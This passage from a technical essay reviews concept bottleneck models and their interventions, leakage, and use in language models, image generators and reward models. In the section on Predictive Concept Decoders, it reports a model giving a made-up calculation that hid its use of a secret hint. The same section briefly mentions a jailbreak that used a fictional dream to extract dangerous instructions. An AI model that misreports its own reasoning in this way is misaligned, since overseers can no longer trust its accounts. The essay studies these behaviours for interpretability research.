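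The performance drops in the last two rows come from networks trained together with their concepts. Performance would probably drop more with a frozen backbone, because the projection also introduces errors in the concepts, and a head that can't use any other information can't compensate for them.

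## Does changing a concept change the answer as it should?

Training can adapt a head to meaningless scores, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the head uses its concepts as their names suggest. An intervention is a more direct test because a person, not the projection, supplies the new score. If the head uses the yellow-belly score as a measure of belly colour, correcting a wrong score should improve the answer. If the head relies on small differences in the score to recognise the species, the correction erases those differences and may make the answer worse. This seems to have happened with the label-free robot classifier, which became less accurate when Skirzyński and colleagues gave it true concept values.

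Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish local edits, which change a concept score for one input, from global edits, which change a weight in the head. A user making a local edit has to know whether the concept is present in the image, while a global edit requires her to judge whether the concept should count towards the class at all, usually from the concept's name alone.

### What it means to set a score

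If the scores are probabilities, a user who sees a yellow belly can set that concept's score to 1, but in most post-hoc bottlenecks they aren't probabilities. In the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a score can be any number. The SVM that supplies a concept vector c also learns an offset b, which isn't included in the score. The boundary between "absent" and "present" is therefore at −b/‖c‖², and a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent.

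The user therefore has to translate her judgement into the model's scale. Suppose yellow-belly scores mostly lie between 0.18 and 0.26, and the head gives the concept a weight of 50 for "warbler". A photograph that scores 0.19 adds 9.5 points to the warbler total. If the user replaces this score with 0.25, a typical score for yellow bellies, the contribution rises to 12.5. If she enters 1 to mean the same thing, it rises to 50 and probably outweighs every other concept.

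*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing the value to give a corrected concept. One, which Koh and colleagues had used, takes the 5th percentile of the model's own scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Another uses probabilities very close to 0 and 1. The two worked equally well for an ordinary bottleneck on the bird dataset. For a model trained on edits that used probabilities near 0 and 1, a summary of accuracy over many corrections (1 is perfect) was 0.885 with those probabilities and 0.780 with percentiles. Percentiles also work badly for rare concepts, because if 2 per cent of birds have hooked beaks, the 95th percentile is probably the score of a bird without one.

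Overlapping concept vectors cause a further problem. In the earlier zebra example, the activations were (2, 1, 0), and setting the stripes score to 0 left the hooves score at 1.5. Those two scores require a first activation of 0 and a second of 3. The edit therefore amounts to tripling the second activation, which the user didn't ask for. If a bottleneck has more concepts than activations, usually no activations would produce the edited scores, so the head receives scores that no image could produce.

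### Deleting a concept from the head

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested global edits in ten scenarios, including one in which tables always appeared with dogs during training. Without a residual path, accuracy on the affected class averaged 65.6 per cent before editing. Deleting the weight of the misleading concept raised it to 68.6 per cent. Also scaling up the class's remaining positive weights, so that their sum matched the total before the deletion, raised it to 75.0 per cent. For example, if the weights for "table" are 3 for dog, 2 for wood and 1 for legs, deleting dog reduces the total from 6 to 3, so the other two weights are doubled to 4 and 2. Retraining on images like those in the test gave an accuracy of 85.9 per cent.

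Most of the improvement came from the rescaling. Deleting "dog" without rescaling lowers the total for "table", which makes the model more likely to choose another class. But all the test images showed the affected class, so larger weights could have raised accuracy just by making the model answer "table" more often.

In these scenarios the researchers already knew which concept to delete. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers or practitioners, had to decide from the concepts' names. Each edited models for nine scenarios, such as one where all the keyboards in the training images appeared with cats. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes, the class to improve, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class, then chose which concepts to delete. They learned how accurate the edited models were only after finishing all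 nine scenarios. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

The table gives accuracy on the affected class. The random deletions matched the volunteers' in number and came from the same ten concepts. The fourth column of figures shows accuracy after an algorithm used the test results to pick the most helpful deletions one at a time.

| Model | Unedited | Random deletions | Volunteers' deletions | Deletions chosen with test results | Retrained |
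|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| With residual path | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy, and eight improved it in every scenario. Their deletions did over 11 points better than random deletions from the same lists. The volunteers had only the concept names to guide them, so their choices should have done no better than chance if the names had been attached to random directions. The study is good evidence that names in a post-hoc bottleneck can match what the head uses, at least for everyday objects and CLIP's text concepts.

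Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. For the keyboards, with a residual path, accuracy on the affected class rose by 26.8 points. With five classes of equal size, that alone would raise overall accuracy by 5.4 points. The actual rise was 4.7 points, so the other four classes lost less than a point each on average.

However, the instructions told volunteers which class to improve and suggested removing unrelated concepts, so the study doesn't show that people would notice such a flaw on their own. Without a residual path, editing raised accuracy by 27 points for keyboards with cats but by only 4 for televisions with fireplaces. On average, editing improved accuracy about half as much as retraining did, though it needed no new images.

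### Whether correct concepts improve the answer

Koh and colleagues objected that, even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change a finished network's activations so that only one concept changes. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at an intermediate layer, using a small set of labelled examples.
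2. For a given image, find new activations z′ that minimise λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).
3. Run the network's remaining layers on z′.

Here c′ contains the user's corrections and, for every other concept, the probe's original prediction. Including those predictions prevents a correction to one concept from changing the scores of overlapping concepts. In the zebra example, the closest activations to (2, 1, 0) with a hooves score of 0 are (0.5, −0.5, 0), but moving there also lowers the stripes score from 2 to 0.5. If the stripes score is held at 2, the closest activations are (2, −2, 0).

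Laguna and colleagues define a model's *intervenability* as

average of (task loss before the edit − task loss after it)

so a positive value means that corrections help. Because a network can be trained to increase this quantity, they also fine-tuned the layers after z while setting a random half of the concepts to their true values. The earlier layers stayed fixed. They compared the result with the original network, a trained-in bottleneck and their own version of a post-hoc bottleneck.

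On artificial data where the concepts fully determined the answer, the post-hoc bottleneck responded to corrections almost as well as the fine-tuned network. But when the concept set contained only 30 of the 120 concepts that mattered, correcting those 30 made the post-hoc bottleneck less accurate, and adding a residual path didn't fix this.

Chest x-rays gave a similar result. The task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 specific labels, such as fracture and pneumonia. Correcting them helped the post-hoc bottleneck slightly, had no effect, or made it worse. Yet its AUROC on the MIMIC-CXR dataset before any corrections was 0.801, higher than the original network's 0.789 and the trained-in bottleneck's 0.765. The true values of all 13 labels would presumably be enough to answer the question almost perfectly, so the head must have been using the scores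 largely for something else. The fine-tuned network started at 0.808 and did improve with corrections.

Low intervenability isn't always a fault. Laguna and colleagues point out that replacing predicted concepts with their true values can't help much if the model already has the concepts right, and shouldn't help if the concepts are irrelevant to the task. Neither explanation fits the x-rays, where the post-hoc bottleneck predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.707.

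High intervenability can also be misleading, because the true concept values may reveal the answer. In the bird and animal datasets, every member of a species has the same labels, so someone who enters them all has practically named the species. In an extreme case, *Caption Bottleneck Models* raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 most often misclassified classes by adding one concept to an image's caption, but took that concept from the list for the correct class.

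The editing procedure affects the results. On the animal data, corrections helped the original network when distance was measured in a straight line but slightly hurt it when distance was measured by cosine. Larger values of λ made edits more effective, but on the artificial data many edited activations already lay outside the normal range at λ = 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from activations that no real input would produce.

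### One correction that updates the others

A person who learns that a bird has a yellow belly may also expect a yellow throat, but correcting the belly score in an ordinary bottleneck doesn't change the throat score. Hoffmann and colleagues add a small module that learns which concepts go together. Here "post-hoc" means that the module is added to a finished concept bottleneck rather than to a network trained without concepts.

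The module works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a concept's probability. It treats the log-odds of all the concepts as a multivariate normal distribution. The bottleneck's predictions supply the means μ, and the module learns the covariances Σ, which record how far concepts rise and fall together. If a user sets the concepts in a group S to the values η′, the means of the rest become

μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × Σ_S,S⁻¹ × (η′ − μ_S)

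Suppose the log-odds are −1 for a yellow belly and −0.5 for a yellow throat, both with variance 1 and with covariance 0.6. The user corrects the belly's log-odds to 3, an increase of 4. The throat's log-odds then rise by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, to 1.9, which raises the probability of a yellow throat from 38 to 87 per cent.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on the bird dataset. The two middle columns of numbers summarise accuracy over the whole range of corrections, where 1 means every answer was right.

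| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Least certain concepts corrected first | Concepts corrected in random order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.893 | 120 minutes |
| Module added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 12 minutes |
| Module trained with interventions | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.885 | 235 minutes |
| Whole model trained with covariances | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.909 | 136 minutes |

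The low-compute version of the module helps with either order of correction. The version trained with interventions helps only if the user corrects the least certain concepts first, and otherwise does worse than no module. The model trained with covariances from the start improves faster over the first few corrections, which matter most because few users would make dozens.

The evidence comes only from the bird dataset, where the labels are assigned by species. Many of the learned correlations therefore reflect which attributes occur in the same species, and the module could wrongly change an unusual bird's predicted concepts to match the rest of its species. The module also makes an intervention less useful as a test, because if the answer changes after one correction, the cause may be any of the concepts the module changed along with it.

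### The case for benign leakage

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts are incomplete, and a leaky one, which lets other information through, may not respond properly to edits. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leaky models can avoid this problem. He says that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and that people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, so a usable model has to leak. He thinks leakage can be harmless if correcting a concept still has the right effect.

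He divides the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is *benign* if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

I(a; b | c) is the information that b adds about a when c is known. X is the input, Y the correct answer and C the true concepts. Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representations of all the concepts except i, and C₋ᵢ is their true values. Sufficiency means the remainders hold everything about the answer that the named concepts miss. Localisation means what a concept contributes to the answer is in the part a user can edit.

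To get such a model, he adds a term to the training loss, which is the ordinary task loss calculated with all the concepts set to their true values. He proves that minimising this term maximises the information about the answer in the remainders, if localisation holds and the head is flexible enough. He doesn't prove localisation itself, but expects it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

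In his main experiment he kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes as concepts. He trained one model with the new term and gave it 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 concepts. For comparison, he trained the head of a strict bottleneck on the true concept values.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed units | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUROC of the concept scores | 0.937 | 0.939 |

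Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the new term, similar models hardly responded to corrections or got worse. Leakage therefore doesn't always prevent useful interventions.

He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the strict one, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the two models rank the named concepts similarly. It doesn't show that the named concepts decide the leaky model's answers, because 500 smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones.

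### Whether the case covers frozen backbones

An ordinary post-hoc bottleneck has one number per concept and no separate remainder, so correcting a concept overwrites any information leaked through its number. Espinosa Zarlenga saw this in trained-in bottlenecks of the same kind, using 9 of 85 animal attributes. With the new term, these bottlenecks were more accurate than a strict bottleneck before correction, but correcting their concepts made them less accurate.

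A residual path provides a remainder, but localisation fails if the path carries all the backbone's activations. The model calculates its concept scores from those activations, so the scores add no information to them. The left side of the localisation condition is then 0, while the right side is positive for any concept that helps to identify the class. The extra units must be able to leave out what the concepts already supply, which is possible if the units are trained with the head.

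Espinosa Zarlenga tried this with one frozen backbone, a network already trained to recognise the 717 kinds of scene in the test. He trained a linear layer on top, with 102 concepts and 100 extra units. With only about 20 images per class, the extra units could easily memorise the training data, so in some versions he randomly switched off 75 per cent of them at each training step. He reports that the new term made such models respond well to corrections, so freezing the backbone doesn't rule this out. But because this backbone had already learned the same task, the result is weak evidence about general-purpose backbones like CLIP's.

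The new term also requires concept labels for the training images, which post-hoc methods are meant to avoid. A model can supply these labels, as in his CIFAR-10 experiment and some of Laguna and colleagues' tests. The corrections then also come from a labelling model, so improvement shows that the bottleneck responds to that model's labels, which may be wrong.

### Whether a good response explains the original answer

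A model can respond perfectly to edits even if the concepts played almost no part in its unedited answers. Suppose a model answers "crow" when this total is above 0:

10 × (black-wings score − 0.5) + contribution of the unnamed units

Suppose also that unedited black-wings scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and that the unnamed units contribute +2 for a crow's shape and −2 for any other. The concept then adds or subtracts at most 0.5, so the unnamed units determine every unedited answer. But an edit sets the score to 0 or 1, which adds or subtracts 5 and outweighs the unnamed units. A user who tried a few edits would conclude that the model recognises crows by their wings, even though its unedited answers depend on shape.

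In the bird experiment, the leaky model must have been right and the strict one wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. The 22 concepts are unlikely to explain many of the leaky model's answers on those photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations may be partial but considers them useful. He argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This argument conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. A strict bottleneck with too few concepts can't do the first, but its concept scores fully account for the head's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

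With benign leakage, corrections therefore remain useful even though the information constraint doesn't hold. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to add what she knows to a model's prediction, but it isn't enough for someone auditing why a model rejected an application, because nobody edited the scores before the model gave its answer. A fairer test for the auditor is to replace each concept score with one from another real image, which keeps it within the normal range, and compare the effect with that of replacing the unnamed units in the same way.

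### What happens before the concept layer

In a post-hoc bottleneck, editing a concept score affects only the new head, because only the head runs after the scores are computed. If lowering the black-wings score changes the answer from "crow" to another bird, the head uses that score, but the backbone may still have recognised the crow by its shape.

The edits of Laguna and colleagues reach slightly further into the original network, because they change its activations and run its remaining layers on the result. For birds and animals, this improved answers even without fine-tuning, which suggests that those layers already used some of the information in the directions the probe had found. On the chest x-rays, the original networks didn't respond to the edits. But in the image classifiers, only the last two layers came after the edit, so the edits didn't test any of the layers that process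 the image. Laguna and colleagues also warn that edits are likely to be spurious if the probe predicts the concepts poorly.

A researcher has to change the image to test the earlier layers, for example by repainting a crow's wings white and leaving everything else alone. If the black-wings score stays high, the projection is basing it on the species rather than the wing colour. If the score falls but the activations that identify a crow hardly change, the backbone is using other features to identify the bird.

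## Does the approach carry over to language models and generators?

A bird classifier can return only the species on its list, but a chatbot or an image generator can produce output about anything. Most people want open-ended output from the largest pretrained models, so the reply to Sutton has to work for chatbots and generators too.

### Why open-ended output is harder

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If this step runs through a concept layer, the concept scores have to contain all the information that affects the choice of the next token.

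Suppose a model that writes news has a strict bottleneck with four yes-or-no concepts: world, sport, business and technology. If exactly one of them applies to each story, the head only ever receives four different patterns, so it has only four sets of probabilities. Throughout a sports story, "the" would be as likely to follow "the" as to follow "won". However good the head is, its average uncertainty about the next token can't fall below

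H(next token | c)

which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the concept values c. A longer list of topics would lower it only a little, because the next token depends mostly on grammar and on the words just before it. A complete concept set would need entries like "the next token finishes the word Baghdad", which would hardly help a reader.

Leakage also builds up over a text. If continuous concept scores leak one bit per token, they could carry 100 bits of information from outside the listed concepts over a 100-token passage.

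### Sorting text into classes

Text classification avoids most of these problems, and the methods for images need few changes. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and got between 208 and 476 per dataset. They used a sentence embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to score every training text against every concept. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear head computes the class.

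Sun and colleagues say they can transform any pretrained language model in this way. But the step that fits the concept layer also adjusts the language model's own weights, so the bottleneck is trained into the model rather than added to a frozen backbone.

They also use the class labels to correct the concept scores. If a concept came from ChatGPT's list for a different class than the text's own, they set its score to 0. The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa, a small language model, as the backbone:

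| Dataset | Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp (customer reviews, 2 classes) | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries, 14 classes) | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

The correction removes almost all of the loss, but it does so by using each review's class to set its concept labels. Every favourable review gets 0 for "overpriced", even one that complains about the price. A unit can therefore do well in training by recognising negative reviews, whatever they complain about. VLG-CBM's bird concepts had the same weakness, and they worked about as well with nonsense names. The uncorrected figures, 0.9 to 5.0 points below the ordinary model, are a better guide to how much performance is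 lost by using concepts.

There is some evidence that the units' names fit. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers the texts that activated a unit most strongly, and the workers rated their agreement with the unit's name at 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. In another test, deleting the "overpriced" unit changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79 per cent of those reviews complained about prices. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate among negative reviews whose prediction didn't change.

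Moreau and colleagues also fine-tuned the backbone for their CLIP-based news classifier, which lost little accuracy. Before they added measures against leakage, its accuracy was 98.1 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent for CLIP fine-tuned without a bottleneck.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, read concepts from several layers of a language model. A small module at each chosen layer turns the activations into concept scores, and the head receives only a summary of each layer's scores. The concept units learn from the task, without concept labels and with a penalty for duplicating one another, and a language model names them afterwards from the phrases that activate them. The layers still pass their full activations to each other, so Ranjbar and colleagues say that the design restricts the route to the answer but not the network's internal computation.

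The accuracy loss again depends on the task. The bottleneck model came close to an unrestricted one on toxic comments but did worse on a dataset of fine-grained emotions, especially for rare emotions. As with image bottlenecks, the gap shrank when the model used a frozen backbone already trained on the task.

They also had a Qwen language model fill in a missing verb from its full vocabulary, as a step towards open-ended output. The version without concepts ranked the candidate words better than the version with them. But deleting the concepts that most supported a word changed the output much more than deleting random ones, so the head was using the concepts, though this doesn't show that their names were right. They did not attempt free writing.

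### Writing text through concepts

Sun and colleagues attempted this by placing a layer of unnamed units next to the concept units. A final linear layer computes the next token from both. They used each dataset's class labels as its concepts, so the model trained on AG News had four, like the imaginary news writer above. The unnamed units have to supply nearly everything else, including the grammar and the facts. In the terms used for image classifiers, these units are a residual path, and the model doesn't meet the output constraint.

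The unnamed units might also carry the topic, and changing the topic score would then have little effect. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to prevent this. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, and train those units to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. If this succeeds, the topic has to come from the concept layer. The aim resembles Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition, which requires everything a concept contributes to lie in the part that a user can edit.

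To test control, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had a separate classifier judge whether the text belonged to the intended class. With Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, it did in 76 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21 to 69 per cent without adversarial training. On AG News the lower figure was 52 per cent, while a model that ignored the setting would score 25 per cent, so Sun and colleagues are too harsh in describing the results without adversarial training as close to random.

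They measured fluency by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that another language model would be choosing between at each step of the text.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama3-8B, with concepts | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama2-13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.3 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
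| Llama2-13B, with concepts | 78.9 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 45.7 |

Perplexity was higher for the concept models than for the ordinary ones in seven of the eight comparisons, and it doubled on Yelp. Sun and colleagues say that the two kinds of model match, arguing that small differences don't matter because perplexity can jump to around 500 when sentences stop being fluent. The concept models probably do write readable sentences, but fluency is a small part of what a language model can do. A model could lose much of its ability to answer questions or write code and still produce fluent film reviews.

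They also built a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot identified harmful requests with 99.96 per cent accuracy, and its replies followed the user's setting 91 per cent of the time. The reply units are useful as a switch, but whoever controls them can also choose toxic replies. A user who sees that the "harmless reply" unit is on still can't tell why the chatbot gave one piece of advice rather than another.

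### Image generators

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, keep the generator frozen, so their design is post-hoc in the full sense. They cut a finished generator into two parts. The first part, g₁, turns random numbers z into an intermediate list w, and the second, g₂, turns w into an image. Between them they insert a concept autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that converts w into concept scores and a decoder D that converts the scores back into something like w. The image is then

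g₂(D(E(g₁(z))))

A classifier's new head can work from concept scores directly, but g₂ only accepts the kind of input it was trained on, so a decoder is necessary. The encoder produces two numbers for each yes-or-no concept, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling", plus 40 unnamed numbers. The eight concepts for faces give 16 named numbers, and the 40 unnamed ones have to hold most of what distinguishes one face from another.

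Training is meant to make the rebuilt images resemble the originals, the scores agree with labels from another model, and an edited score produce a correspondingly edited image. To edit a concept, the user swaps its two numbers, which avoids having to decide how large a score must be to mean "present", as one must with classifiers.

Kulkarni and colleagues also edited w without using the decoder. They search for a small change to w, at most 0.1 in any entry, that makes the encoder predict the desired concept, then pass the changed w straight to g₂. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues edit classifier activations in much the same way. Because this method doesn't need a decoder, Kulkarni and colleagues also trained an encoder alone, which they call a concept controller.

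The table gives results for faces from StyleGAN2, a generator that produces an image in a single pass. Steerability is the share of images initially lacking the target concept in which a separate classifier finds it after editing. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Steerability | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 7.66 |
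| Through the concept autoencoder, unedited | – | 9.52 |
| Through the concept autoencoder, numbers swapped | 40.3% | 9.65 |
| Edit to w, guided by the autoencoder's encoder | 61.7% | 7.67 |
| Edit to w, guided by the concept controller | 68.0% | 7.65 |

Image quality falls when the image passes through the concept layer, and edits succeed less often. On birds, swapping the numbers worked only 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent for edits to w. The two methods that keep the original quality give up the output constraint, since g₂ receives w without translating it into concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues accept that the controller is not a concept bottleneck. It gives a user good control, but its concept scores describe the image without determining it.

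Steerability also doesn't measure unwanted changes. An edit that adds a smile counts as a success even if it also changes the hair colour, which Kulkarni and colleagues name as a limitation. In their check, human judges roughly agreed with the classifier. For swapped numbers, people saw the intended smile in 77 per cent of images and the classifier detected it in 66 per cent.

The main results rely on labels from classifiers trained with human annotations. When CLIP supplied the labels instead, without any human annotation, the encoder's accuracy fell from 86 to 67 per cent, and steerability by swapping fell from 40 to 21 per cent. Adding 128 human-labelled images raised accuracy to 76 per cent but barely improved steerability. Meeting the reply's third premise, that nobody has to specify the concepts by hand, therefore roughly halves the user's control here.

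Diffusion models pose a further difficulty because they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, so the early steps contain too little image for any concept to be recognisable. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore switch the concept layer on only for the last 40 per cent of the noise scale, or about 20 of the 50 steps. The earlier steps, which probably determine much of the composition, bypass the concepts.

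### Reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which gives each reply a score meant to reflect what people prefer. Its output is a single number, so a short list of concepts is less of a handicap. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, score a reply y to a prompt x on ten concepts, such as correctness, safety and verbosity, and compute

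reward = w(x) · c(x, y)

where c is the list of concept scores and w is a list of weights that depends on the prompt. The preference between two replies to the same prompt therefore depends only on how their concept scores differ.

The evidence for this design is thin. The experiments compare ways of choosing which concept labels to request from GPT-4o, and they show that a good choice speeds up learning of the concepts. They don't compare the reward model with an unrestricted one, so they can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. Some of the concepts, such as "helpfulness", also come close to restating the preference, so they explain little about why a reply won. A chatbot trained on such rewards would have no concept layer of its own.

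### A bottleneck for the explainer

Given these losses, one could leave the model unrestricted and require only the explanation to pass through concepts. The research organisation Transluce does this in a system that Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stays frozen and works as usual. The explainer has two parts:

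1. An encoder reads the model's activations at one middle layer. For each token, it scores 32,768 directions and keeps only the 16 highest scores.
2. A decoder, which is a lightly adapted copy of the same language model, receives those scores and a question in plain English, such as whether the model is using a shortcut. It never receives the original activations.

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Training needs no concept labels. Huang and colleagues run the encoder on the activations for one part of a web text passage and train the decoder to predict the tokens that follow. Afterwards, they train only the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user. A separate automated system writes a description of each direction.

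The decoder can reveal information that the model's own answers leave out. In one test, the model received the answer to a question like "What is the 9,950th prime?" as a secret hint. When later asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to give a made-up calculation, whereas the decoder often mentioned the hint. In another test, Huang and colleagues used a fictional dream to get the model to give dangerous instructions. The decoder identified the trick in 50 per cent of cases, while every other method did so in under 30 per cent.

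The bottleneck still reduces performance, but in the explainer rather than in the model being explained. With a different technique, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder detected the danger. The version without a bottleneck was also the best at revealing the secret hint.

The concept list can also be hard to read. A 16-token passage can produce 256 concept scores, and some of the concept descriptions are vague. When the model refused harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. Huang and colleagues found supporting evidence in 48 of 50 cases, where one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless texts too.

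Their evidence is stronger for an arithmetic mistake. The model often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and in over 90 per cent of such comparisons, concepts related to dates were among the most active. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. Here a concept that people can name seems to be part of the model's own computation, as the internal constraint would require, even though nobody trained the model to use it. One example can't show how much of a large model's computation works like this.

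### Why Steinhardt thinks this fits the bitter lesson

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind the system, gives the general argument in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He suggests choosing a task that an AI assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about another network's internals, such as predicting what that network will do. Developers can then train the assistant on as much data as possible and give people some way to extract what it has learned. He feels this approach is the most aligned with the bitter lesson because the assistant improves with more computation and data.

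Having an assistant predict the model's behaviour responds to the objection that more computation doesn't reliably make a concept list more readable. The assistant can be optimised to predict well, and anyone can check its predictions against what the model does. Steinhardt values concept lists because people can inspect them, and he would be open to richer forms such as logical formulas.

The training doesn't fully answer the objection, because it makes the concepts legible to the decoder rather than to a person. Huang and colleagues call the decoder a very rough proxy for a human. A decoder that is a capable language model may effectively use combinations of scores that no person could follow.

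The scaling results are mixed as well. More training data improved the explainer on most tests and made the concepts easier to describe, but these gains began to level off at around 100 million tokens, a tiny amount for a language model. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, with 50 active concepts allowed per token, overtook the explainer's encoder. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training objective is too easy, in which case a better one might allow further gains. They studied only one model, so the results can't show whether explanations stay as good when the model being explained is larger.

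The approach gives up the constraint that the model's output depend only on the concept scores, and applies it only to the explainer's answers. Deleting "explosives" from the concept list therefore changes the explanation but not what the model writes.

The second premise of the reply to Sutton, that the model loses no capability, holds completely because nobody has altered the model. But the fourth premise, that the concepts constrain the model, is false. This may not matter to someone who wants a warning that a model is about to do harm, since an accurate prediction is enough for that, but it does matter to someone who wants a guarantee that the model decides only on stated grounds.

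### How large the models have been

The largest model that Sun and colleagues converted is Llama2-13B, from 2023. They also seem to have retrained it, because the backbone's weights appear in their training losses and the process takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues kept an 8-billion-parameter model frozen, but its answers don't pass through the concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the generator frozen and ran the image through the concept layer, but their generators produce only faces or birds. Guide Labs built concepts into Steerling-8B from the start of training.

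None of these groups tested a frontier model, and none had a frozen general-purpose language model generate open-ended text through a bottleneck of named concepts, which is the case that matters most for the reply to Sutton.

The results for Llama3-8B and Llama2-13B don't show a trend with size either. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the concept layer raised perplexity less in the larger model on Yelp and AG News, but more on SST2 and DBpedia. The two models also belong to different generations, so size isn't the only difference. A proper test would use several sizes of one model family and measure performance on the tasks people use such models for, including reasoning and code. For the most capable models, the companies that own them would probably have to run the test, because fitting a concept layer requires access to activations that outsiders rarely get.

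## Is it better to train the concepts in from the start?

A company that trains its own language model can add concepts during training instead of afterward. Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling-8B from the start of training and recommends the method for much larger models. This is a rival reply to the bitter lesson, because a concept layer that learns from the same data and computation as the rest of the model might improve with scale instead of holding the model back.

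### The case against adding concepts afterwards

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so a trained model need not contain variables that match human concepts. A probe can find a concept in a model's activations even if the model never uses it, and researchers have trained accurate probes on randomised embeddings. Sparse autoencoders, which several post-hoc methods use to find concepts, learn different directions from different random seeds. Equally accurate models can also support contradictory explanations of the same answer, so an explanation may depend on which model training happened to produce.

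The company sets five conditions for a good explanation:

1. The variables it refers to take part in computing the output.
2. It correctly predicts what an edit to them will do.
3. Training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
4. The names describe the variables accurately.
5. The variables account for a stated share of the prediction.

A post-hoc bottleneck with a linear head and no residual path meets the first two requirements, since the head uses the concept scores and its weights show what any edit will do. It also meets the fifth, because nothing else reaches the head. However, its concept names can be inaccurate, and edits can fail when they give the head values it never received in training. So only some of the objections to probes apply to post-hoc bottlenecks.

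To deal with contradictory explanations, Guide Labs fixes the concept list before training so that every run uses the same vocabulary. But a developer can also fit one list to many frozen backbones. Either way, the same concept can still have different weights in two models.

The bird experiments of Koh and colleagues are better evidence for training the concepts in, because probes did much worse in them than trained-in bottlenecks. Training can make a backbone separate concepts that it would otherwise blur together.

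### A concept library made by language models

Steerling's training data needed concept labels, and Guide Labs used other models to produce them:

1. The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, described each passage with free-form tags, which gave about 14 million different tags.
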